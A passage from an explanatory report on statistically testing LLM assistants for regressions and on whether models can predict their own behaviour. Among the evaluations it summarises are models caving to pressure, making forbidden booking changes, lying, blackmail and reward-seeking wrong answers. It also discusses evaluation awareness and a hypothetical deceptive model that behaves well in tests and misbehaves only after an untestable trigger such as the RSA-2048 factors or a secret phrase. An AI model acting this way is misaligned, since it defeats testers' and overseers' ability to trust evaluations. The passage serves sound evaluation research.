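Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version that tests only for a decline and calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. The probability of 40 or more heads in 65 tosses is about 0.04. The same data are therefore significant under one form of the test but not the other, so a team that picks the form after seeing the results can get the answer it wants. Reporting the size of the change with a confidence interval is more useful. Here the fall is 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a fall of 3 points. If a 3-point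 fall would matter to the shop, it needs more test cases before it can call the assistant unchanged.

The exact test also works on small slices. The shop's slice of several small refunds has only 40 cases, and its passes fell from 39 to 31. If nine cases got worse and one got better, the decline is probably real, because the chance of nine or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

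Pairing saves more cases when fewer results flip. The power formula that Kübler and colleagues derive implies that a paired test needs about (z₁ + z₂)² × f / d² cases, where f is the share of cases that flip and d is the fall in the pass rate. If 5% of cases flip, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 340 cases, compared with 460 for an unpaired test. But if every case had the same 98% chance of passing before and 95% after, 6.8% would flip and the paired test would need about 470, so pairing would save nothing. Pairing helps when some cases are reliably harder than others. The shop can take a first estimate of f from the old version's comparison with itself, though an upgrade will probably produce more flips than a rerun.

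A significant fall in score doesn't show what caused it. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. The score fell much less when they ran the same compressed model in different serving software, and they concluded that the first software probably had a bug.

### Repeating a case

If the shop reaches 460 trials by running 46 cases ten times each, it learns less about how the assistant treats customers in general than it would from 460 different cases. Suppose 98 of 100 cases always pass and 2 always fail. Running each case ten times produces 1,000 trials, but the shop's estimate is no better than if it had run each case once.

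Most suites fall between that extreme and full independence. If r is the correlation between two trials of the same case, k trials per case give as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) separate cases. With 300 cases, ten trials each and r = 0.4, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 650 independent ones. A tester who puts 3,000 into the sample-size formula will be far too confident in the result.

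Repeats have a narrower use, which is to help find out whether the assistant has changed on these particular 300 cases. They average out the random draw, so a case that passes 70% of the time no longer looks like a pass one month and a failure the next. The shop can calculate each case's pass rate under each version and run a permutation test on the 300 differences. A program randomly swaps the old and new labels within each case, thousands of times, and counts how often shuffling produces a fall as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues recommend permutation tests whenever scores aren't simply pass or fail.

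They also suggest dropping cases that never flip, since those cost money without revealing a difference. In ten runs of Llama-3.1 8B with a little randomness on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of 12,032 questions got the same verdict every time. The remaining questions still included 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another. Dropping stable cases seems sensible for compression, which mostly adds small errors to an existing model, but risky for an upgrade. In Ma and colleagues' study of model updates, most regressions fell on inputs where all 20 samples had agreed. The shop's plainest cases, such as a polite request for $500, may go a year without flipping, but they are also the most important ones to keep.

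Repeated trials also measure consistency. Anthropic uses pass^k for the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. For the earlier agent, which succeeds in 75% of attempts, pass^3 is 42% and pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%. Pass@k is the relevant figure for a programmer who can check several attempts and keep one. The shop needs pass^k because its refund limit has to hold every time.

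Pass^3 has to be calculated for each case and then averaged, because the suite's average success rate does not determine it. With an average of 75%, pass^3 is 42% if every case passes 75% of the time, but 75% if three quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail. For a case that passed 8 of 10 trials, the best estimate of pass^3 is the share of possible groups of three trials that contain only passes, 56/120 ≈ 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

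A high k also makes a small decline look large. When a success rate falls from 98% to 95%, pass^10 falls from 82% to 60%. The larger drop isn't stronger evidence of a change, because each observation of pass^10 requires ten trials.

### Many checks at once

A team with 200 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will get 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average from an assistant that hasn't changed. If a single alarm blocks an upgrade, the team will almost never release one.

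The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of the 200 must reach p < 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but the test loses power. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% now takes about 1,390 trials per version instead of 460. On a small slice, a regression may be impossible to establish. Eleven flips that all go from pass to fail have an exact p-value of 1/2,048 ≈ 0.0005, which is too high.

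With only four slices, the correction reduces the test's sensitivity modestly. Each p-value has to reach 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and the one for the shop's small refunds, at 0.011, just does. The Holm–Bonferroni method is somewhat less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.40, only the first counts as a real change under Bonferroni. Under Holm–Bonferroni the second counts too, because 0.015 is below 0.0167, and the procedure stops at the third.

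If the team needs only one verdict for the whole suite, it can combine the evidence. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways. The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks, which works best when a decline is spread across them. The "max drop" test takes the worst decline and uses simulation to find how large the worst decline usually is by chance. Fisher's method combines the p-values, so many weak signs can add up to a strong one. For example, two independent slices with p = 0.08 each give a combined p of about 0.04.

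Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives p < 0.05, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. This weakens their claim to detect declines of 0.3 points. That claim rests on a version of Llama-3.3 70B that lost 0.29 points, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the smallest by three, to correct for running three tests, gives 0.075, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss on the smaller Llama is much stronger, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002.

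Rerunning the checks that raised an alarm is often more efficient than correcting for false alarms. The shop can run all 200 checks at 5%, then rerun only the ones that raised an alarm, on new cases. Of ten false alarms, an average of 0.5 will recur in the second round. A real fall will usually show up again if the second round has enough cases.

### Stopping early

These sample sizes are expensive when testing agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a regression check with 50 scenarios and 100 trials of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, based on 5,000 complex runs at $5 to $15 each.

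Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as p drops below 0.05 can save money, but it raises the false alarm rate because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. With five equally spaced checks, the rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every trial without that penalty. The tester chooses two success rates to distinguish, such as an acceptable 90% and an unacceptable 80%, and keeps a running total. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118 and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693, so one failure cancels almost six successes. With a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one, the agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. An agent can therefore pass after 20 successes in a row or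 fail after five failures in a row.

A fixed-size test of the same two rates needs about 100 trials. Bhardwaj gives an example in which the sequential test needs 52 trials on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. His own formulas give about 54 in both cases, which still reduces the number of trials by nearly half. The sequential test takes longest, about 80 trials on average, when the true rate is between 80% and 90%.

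The order of the cases matters. If the shop ran its 80 polite requests for one large refund first, the test would end after 20 passes, before reaching the slice that had declined. The shop would need to shuffle the cases or run a separate test for each slice.

### AgentAssay

AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj released in March 2026, is a framework that uses these methods to test agents. It puts a 95% confidence interval around the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 trials the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials the lower end just exceeds 85%, and the agent passes.

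When comparing a run with a baseline, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. It reports a pass only if the fall is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a fall of that size. The shop's overall score fell from 295 to 289 out of 300, which gives p ≈ 0.06 when the two runs are treated as separate samples. If the shop cares about falls of 3 percentage points and wants 80% power, the verdict is inconclusive, because 300 trials give only 64% power. "Inconclusive" describes this evidence better than "no significant change". Oddly, a fall that is certain but smaller than the minimum also counts as inconclusive, however many trials the team runs.

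The framework has two other main ways to save trials. It reduces each run to a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as the tools used and the structure of the steps, and compares whole fingerprints instead of single pass-or-fail verdicts. It also reuses recorded runs wherever a check doesn't need new ones.

Bhardwaj evaluated AgentAssay with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, using 7,605 trials that cost $227. In a comparison of testing methods on four of the models, a fixed-size check took 100 trials and the sequential test took 22. Using fingerprints reduced this to about 20, with a reported detection power of 86%, compared with 0% for tests that used only pass/fail results. The full system used recorded runs instead of new trials and had a reported power of 94%.

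These results are much weaker than they look. The agents passed every trial in the comparison, so the 0% only reflects that there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. When every trial is a pass, the sequential test's running total drops by the same amount each time, so the test always stops at the same point. This is presumably why the 22 trials had no variation, and an agent that sometimes fails would need more. The fingerprints did pick up differences in the agents' runs, but Bhardwaj had not yet tested them on regressions he had introduced on purpose. Some of the power figures are also inconsistent, with 79% and 98% in the text but 86% and 94% in the table of results.

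The saving of 100% can't apply to a new version either because, as Bhardwaj points out, a new version has no recorded runs. Recorded runs can replace the baseline half of a comparison, but the new version still needs its own trials. His calculations also assume that trials are independent, which fails if a provider returns stored answers to repeated inputs or updates the model during testing. Huo and colleagues, reviewing the field in August 2026, found no comprehensive framework for managing this kind of randomness across models, tools, memory and outside systems.

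### Checking whether it is still the same model

A provider can change the model, or the software that serves it, without changing the address to which customers send requests. Rerunning a whole test suite every hour to catch this would be expensive, so several groups have looked for cheaper tests that check only whether the outputs still come from the same distribution.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text for features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They then compared the scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of last month's replies had fewer than 50 words and only 35% of this month's do, the gap at 50 words is 25 percentage points. The method could distinguish between models,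 but most of them were OpenAI completion models of very different abilities, and a small update to one model is harder to detect.

Token probabilities contain more information than the text, because they also show how likely the other candidate tokens were. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values also vary between identical requests, so the method averages each token's value over several requests in each of two periods, then averages the absolute differences between the periods. If one token's average moves from −1.2 to −1.5 and another's from −2.0 to −1.8, the distance is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25. A permutation test then gives the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing has changed.

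To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by extra training, removing weights and adding noise. They also compared each original with itself 1,000 times to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. The method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one in about 92% of comparisons, compared with 88% for a method based on 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compared longer replies. It could detect some kinds of change after a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

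They then monitored 189 addresses from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The threshold for flagging a change was strict, at 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so random noise is an unlikely explanation for most of the 37, but smaller changes may have been missed.

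The method needs a provider that reveals token probabilities, and only 23% of the working addresses on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is for users without special access, and its analysis uses the first token of a reply.

A positive result from such a test means that the probabilities on the fixed prompt have shifted. It doesn't show whether the provider replaced the model, compressed it or bought different chips, or whether any behaviour the shop cares about has changed. The two versions could differ slightly in thousands of token probabilities and still both refuse 98% of excessive refunds. At one address they monitored, Chauvin and colleagues found that the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. They attributed this to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

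The test can also miss changes. A provider could make replies shorter at busy times without affecting the first token, or recognise the monitoring requests and send them to the old model. A bare "x" also bypasses the shop's system prompt and tools, so the test would miss any mistake the shop's staff had made in them. The test is probably most useful for deciding when to run the refund suite, which costs $2 a time. The shop could send the prompt every hour and run the suite whenever the probabilities shift, and after each change of its own.

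## Predicting a response from earlier observations

After a year of tests, the shop's staff will say they know what the assistant does when a customer asks for $140. They may mean that it would refuse if the same customer sent the same message again, that it would refuse a similar message it has never received, or that it would still refuse after the provider releases a new version of the model. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence, because a record that supports one may not support the others.

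### The same request, a new request and a new version

The shop needs reruns of its current configuration to predict how the assistant will respond to the same request. If the assistant refused in 98 of 100 runs, 98% is a sensible estimate of the chance that it will refuse next time. A single earlier reply can be a much worse predictor, since two runs of a case that passes 70% of the time agree only 58% of the time. When the verdict rarely changes between runs, as in the identical reruns by Kübler and colleagues, predicting the same verdict as last time works very well.

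To predict the reply to a new request, the shop needs to have tested requests that resemble it in the ways that affect the assistant's reply. If the shop had tested only plain requests for $140, which the assistant always refused, it would predict a 100% refusal rate for customers who cite an earlier promise by staff. The actual rate for those customers would be 60%, and testing another thousand plain requests would not correct the prediction.

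The relevant evidence about a new version comes from running it and the old version on the same inputs. Ma and colleagues and Xu and Wu each made such comparisons and found that only a minority of cases got worse after an update. A good first guess for a single case is therefore that the result will be the same as last time, but no known signal reliably identifies the exceptions. Forecasting the rates for a whole release is a separate problem, which developers approach by replaying real traffic.

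### Scoring a prediction

A prediction such as "it should be fine" can't turn out wrong. For a prediction that the shop can check, the forecaster writes down the property, the cases, the configuration and a probability before the run. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far off the probability was:

(p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a case a 0.9 chance of passing scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25 on every case.

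Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe. Suppose the assistant passes a case 80% of the time. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average. Raising it to 1.0 to sound confident, or lowering it to 0.6 to sound careful, worsens the average to 0.20. No forecast can be expected to beat 0.16 on this case, because the remaining error comes from the random draw of tokens.

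A Brier score is hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with. The natural comparison is the no-change forecast, which predicts that a behaviour's rate will equal its last measured rate. This forecast requires no insight, so a forecaster who can't beat it has not shown any knowledge beyond what was already measured.

Suppose that, before the upgrade described earlier, a member of staff suspected that the new model would judge each small refund separately. She lowered the forecast for that slice to 0.80 and, out of general caution, set the others at 0.95:

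| Slice | No-change forecast | Staff forecast | Passes after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large refund, polite customer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 80 of 80 |
| One large refund, angry customer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 80 of 80 |
| Several small refunds on one order | 0.975 | 0.80 | 31 of 40 |
| Valid request, should be paid | 0.97 | 0.95 | 98 of 100 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0352 | 0.0315 | |

Her forecast scored about 10% better overall than the no-change forecast, entirely because of the small refunds. If that slice had stayed at 39 of 40, she would have scored 0.0155, worse than the no-change forecast's 0.0099. Her result is also weak evidence of skill, because the nine failures probably had a common cause, which would make it one correct guess about one upgrade rather than 300 separate ones. The shop would have to track her forecasts over several upgrades to find out whether her suspicions are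 worth acting on.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can predict how the score of a training run will develop. They were more accurate than simply repeating the last observed value on some collections of runs, but no forecaster was consistently more accurate across collections. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run, rather than just its curve so far, increased its error by 27%. This suggests that predictions of a deployed model's response may also be only about as accurate as assuming it will repeat its last one, but it is only a parallel, because training scores aren't behaviours of a deployed model.

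### Asking the model

The no-change forecast cannot be used for a situation that nobody has tested, because there is no earlier rate to carry forward. An easy alternative is to ask the model what it would do. In September 2026, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar) compared such answers with measured behaviour.

They used nine evaluations. Three used a standard set of exam questions to measure accuracy, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and how often it picks a wrong answer that earns more points. Two put the model in the role of an airline agent and counted forbidden changes to bookings and transfers to human staff. The other four covered demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail.

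Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total. They divided every evaluation into conditions, such as the 57 subjects of the exam questions, and measured a rate for each condition. They held out some conditions, including all the blackmail scenarios, and used the rest to choose each prediction method's settings. They then scored the methods once on the held-out conditions.

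The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements and 0 when there is no linear relation. Unlike the Brier score, the correlation is unaffected if every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount. For example, predictions of 0%, 10% and 20% for measured rates of 30%, 40% and 50% correlate perfectly, although each is 30 points too low.

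| Method of prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The model does so after reading its own record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) reads the same record | 0.28 |
| The model reads the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
| The model reads them and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
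| Other models read them and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The two results that use the model's record cover eight evaluations, because the blackmail scenarios had no earlier conditions to draw on.

When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, so its self-description gives no indication of which subjects it is more likely to do this in. Ranking the subjects by the other models' average behaviour gave a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's actual behaviour.

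### The noise ceiling and the model-specific share

Part of the gap between these correlations and 1 comes from measurement error. If a model's true rate is 30% and a tester measures it with 20 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Because of this error, even someone who predicted every true rate exactly would get a correlation below 1 with the measured rates. That correlation is called the noise ceiling.

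Suppose the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The reliability, which is the share of the measured variation that is real, is then 15² / (15² + 10²) ≈ 0.69. Its square root, about 0.83, is the highest correlation with the measured rates that a prediction can be expected to reach. Blandfort and Pawar dropped combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. Relative to this ceiling, the median correlation was 0.27 when models predicted their own behaviour after reading the exact questions, and 0.69 when the other models' average behaviour served as the prediction. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the models' poor self-prediction.

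The ceiling also makes it possible to estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the ceiling, the model-specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.83, the share is about 0.48. In the experiment, it was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions and about 0.97 for forbidden changes to bookings. The share for exam questions was low because models do badly on largely the same subjects, so someone could predict a model's weak subjects correctly without knowing anything specific to that model. These figures depend on which other models are compared, and they are upper limits on what a model could report about itself.

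Two further comparisons suggest that the models' answers describe AI assistants in general. Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not make the predictions less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers correlated about as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this general picture from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. The shop's staff could also end up describing assistants in general. If they predict that the assistant will apologise and offer to fetch a colleague, they will often be right, but they would probably be right about a competitor's assistant too.

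Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower the rates they gave by 15 points on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory in de Groot's sense. They had made thirteen other predictions in advance, of which nine were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong.

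The figure of 0.53 relies on an average of other models' measurements on the same conditions, so it doesn't show that a team can predict behaviour in a situation nobody has tested. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate what models have in common, not as a target that self-prediction has to reach. The figure is still relevant to predicting how a new version will behave. If the shop has run several models on its cases, their average may indicate where an untested version is likely to have trouble.

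Predicting from other models' results would probably work less well for the refund limit. The most similar of the nine evaluations tests an airline agent that has to follow company policy while a customer keeps pushing for something the policy forbids. There, the other models' average had a correlation of −0.09 with a model's violations, and no method did better than 0.24. Each model had only seven held-out conditions, so these correlations are very uncertain, but they are no reason for the shop to replace its own tests with another model's results.

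Several frontier models never showed the harmful behaviour in some evaluations, which left no differences to predict. Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't rule out evaluation awareness as the reason the behaviour was absent.

### Training a model to predict itself

Training a model to predict its own behaviour may work better than asking it to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it had access to information the records did not contain. Other experiments found no such advantage. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

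Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own behavioural records, but the training also changed the models' behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 40% of the time. After training on that record, it might answer "40%", which was its rate before training, but now give in 25% of the time. The gains in self-prediction were also limited to material close to the training data and did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

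*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reduces this drift. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about what the assistant will do or has done. In one stage of training, the observer estimates the probability that the assistant would show a behaviour after an edit to the prompt, and is rewarded based on the Brier score of that estimate against the rate in real samples. Further training steps keep the assistant's replies close to the original model's.

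On five tests of detecting misbehaviour, the observer scored 0.907 on average. The score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. Access to the model's own weights therefore seems to help after suitable training, which makes the negative results in *Strangers to Themselves* look less like a permanent limit. But the five tests used finished conversations, so they are only indirect evidence that an observer can forecast what the assistant will do next.

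### Predicting a rerun from one reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long working, or reasoning trace, before they answer. In June 2026, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used these traces to predict whether a model would give the same answer again. They call their trained predictors Behavior Forecasters, and build one as follows:

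1. They run the target model ten times on a prompt, with its usual random sampling, and extract the final answer from each run.
2. They label each run with the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. If seven runs answered "true" and three "false", each "true" run gets 6/9 ≈ 0.67 and each "false" run gets 2/9 ≈ 0.22.
3. They copy the target model and attach a small network that condenses a prompt, trace and answer into one number between 0 and 1.
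4. They train the copy and the small network together to predict the label from a single run.

After training, the forecaster uses one new run to estimate the chance that a rerun would give the same answer, without running the target model again. If the shop's assistant were a reasoning model, the shop could send decisions with low estimates to staff.

Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces as text. They scored each method by how well it ranked runs from the least to the most repeatable, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740, GPT-5.4 scored 0.224 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.267. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power estimated for the other two methods.

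The traces seem to contain information that helps the forecaster. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster scored 0.568 with the trace and 0.316 with only the prompt and the answer. The frontier models' low scores suggest that much of this information is not apparent from reading the trace as English. A trace can be worded confidently even when the next run reaches a different answer.

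These results support predictions about the same input again, on the kind of material the forecaster was trained on. They transfer poorly to other material. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for OLMo on two of three datasets, which covered factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems, and tested each on the remaining one:

| Dataset left out | Score without further training | Score after brief training on it |
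|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 |

For logic puzzles, the untrained forecaster's ranking was no better than chance. A team that moved such a forecaster to a new task would first have to collect repeated runs on that task, which it had hoped to avoid.

A second type of forecaster predicts how the answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt, which is a limited form of predicting the response to a new input. This type transferred better, scoring 0.368 to 0.650 on the datasets left out of training. In the shop's case, it might estimate whether the assistant would still have paid if the customer had not mentioned a promise.

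### Probes with an error bound

Some predictions are possible before the model writes a word. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations.

Ashok and May ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts and stored the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. They also recorded what the model eventually did, such as answering or refusing. They then trained a probe to predict the outcome from the activations alone, and used a separate validation set to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were correct. In use, the probe makes a prediction only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the model writes its reply as usual.

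The probe was confident enough to predict refusal or compliance for 83% of harmful and harmless requests. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made predictions for 44% and 15% of the questions. On each of the three sets, more than 90% of its predictions were correct. Accuracy fell as low as 84% when it predicted whether a reply would follow a required data format. Longer replies were also somewhat harder to predict.

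The error bound comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the shop has 99 validation cases, scores each by how badly the probe misjudged what the assistant did, and sets a limit at the 90th smallest score. If the next case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit. The shop can then list every behaviour whose score would be within the limit, and the list will contain the real behaviour at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the probe is, though a bad probe will produce long lists that are of little use.

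The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the validation cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. A model update breaks this assumption because the validation scores reflect the old version's activations and behaviour, while the new case comes from a different system. If the new version pays in situations where the old one refused, the probe will misjudge many more cases, and their scores will fall in the last ten places. The bound on the probe's error rate is no longer guaranteed, although the probe may still work by luck. A new system prompt or a different mix of customers can break the assumption in the same way. To restore the bound, the shop has to collect validation cases from the new configuration.

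The bound also applies only to the average over all new cases, not to the cases in which the probe is confident. If the probe predicts a single outcome in 15 of 100 cases and gives uninformative lists that include the correct outcome in the other 85, ten of the 15 single predictions could be wrong without violating a 90% bound. Ashok and May's threshold is meant to control accuracy among confident predictions, but it is set by matching a rate measured on the validation set. That rate has sampling error, which may be one reason for the 84%.

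He and Jiralerspong (2026) extended this approach from a single outcome to the range of possible answers in *Context-Answer Metamodels*. They trained predictors on up to 500,000 prompts with four answers each. The predictors use the activations for a prompt to estimate the average activations of the answers and how much these vary between answers. One predictor ranked prompts by this variation with a score of 0.83 on familiar types of prompt and 0.61 to 0.68 on unfamiliar ones, but it overestimated the variation by 50% to 100%. This adds to the evidence that a model's activations help predict how repeatable its response to an input will be.

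He and Jiralerspong also found that activations from Qwen2.5 could predict the answer activations of the newer Qwen3.5, and of Gemma 4 from another company, almost as well as those models' own activations could. They trained each predictor on answers from the model it was meant to predict, so the result doesn't show that a predictor fitted to an old version works on a new one. The result fits better with the finding that models have a lot in common, since much of what determines an answer seems to lie in the prompt.

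### Grading developers on their predictions

Most claims that a system is safe to release involve predictions about situations nobody has tested. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes testing how good developers are at such predictions. His main example is a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release:

1. The developer submits a model with its evaluation results.
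2. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer receives a detailed description of the new tests but works in a monitored setting where it can't run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release. A company could also use the procedure internally to decide how much to trust its own tests.

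Chan's example treats 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions as chance, which is fair only when successes and failures are about equally common. If the shop's assistant passes 98% of cases, a forecaster who always answers "pass" will be right 98% of the time. Asking forecasters for probabilities and comparing their Brier scores with that of the no-change forecast would set a standard that is harder to meet without real knowledge.

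Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. *Strangers to Themselves* implies that this group should also see other models' results on the same tests. Otherwise a developer could look well informed about its model by predicting what almost any assistant would do.

Underestimating what a dangerous model can do is worse than overestimating it, because the public may bear the harm. A regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily, but developers would then have a reason to overestimate everything. As possible remedies, Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for developers that consistently overestimate. He is also unsure whether making predictions is worth the effort, because a developer in doubt could run a wider range of evaluations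 instead.

AI safety researchers debated a stricter version in 2023. A developer would have to predict the probabilities of a model's next tokens on hundreds of prompts chosen by a government, with an average error within a fixed limit. The developer could not run the model, or use any other AI system whose outputs it could not predict in the same way. Even the proposer doubted that anyone could currently do this for a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

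The main objection is that even if prediction succeeds, the cases that matter most may be ones nobody can run in advance. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it could be in a test and misbehave only after a cue that testers can't produce. The usual example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained the number's factors would pass every test, because no tester could write that prompt, and accurate predictions about ordinary prompts would not reveal the misbehaviour.

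Developers could also predict a model's outputs well without understanding the model. Someone who knows a lot about text on the web can guess many of a language model's outputs. A developer could train a similar model and watch what it does. A developer could also cheat by training the original model to give simple, predictable replies unless a prompt begins with a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

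The proposer replied that a model would not realistically learn the RSA-2048 case, and that very precise predictions across many prompts would eventually require knowledge of the model's internal workings. The critic answered that this may be true, but that nobody has strong enough evidence for it to declare a model safe on that basis. The proposer accepted this and withdrew the claim that passing the test would be sufficient, but kept the test as one evaluation among several. In 2024 the proposer stopped endorsing the proposal altogether. One suggestion from the exchange does address shallow predictions: developers could be required to predict what happens after someone switches off parts of the network, where knowledge of web text would help much less.

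The objection seems right about successful predictions, but it leaves Chan's argument from failed predictions largely intact. If a developer can't predict its model's behaviour on new tests of a familiar task, it has little basis for confidence about rarer and stranger situations. Predicting those tests well shows that the developer understands similar cases, but it still needs a different kind of evidence for failures too rare to appear in any test.

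## Forecasting a new release from earlier traffic

Chan's procedure relies on a regulator to write new tests. A company whose product is already in use can also find situations that a new model has never faced in its customers' conversations with the old model. In June 2026 OpenAI described how it replays such conversations with an unreleased model and uses the replies to forecast how often that model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

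### Replaying old conversations

The method is called deployment simulation and has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
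4. The developer adds any that matter to its list, fixes a grader for each behaviour on the list, and measures how often each occurs in the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

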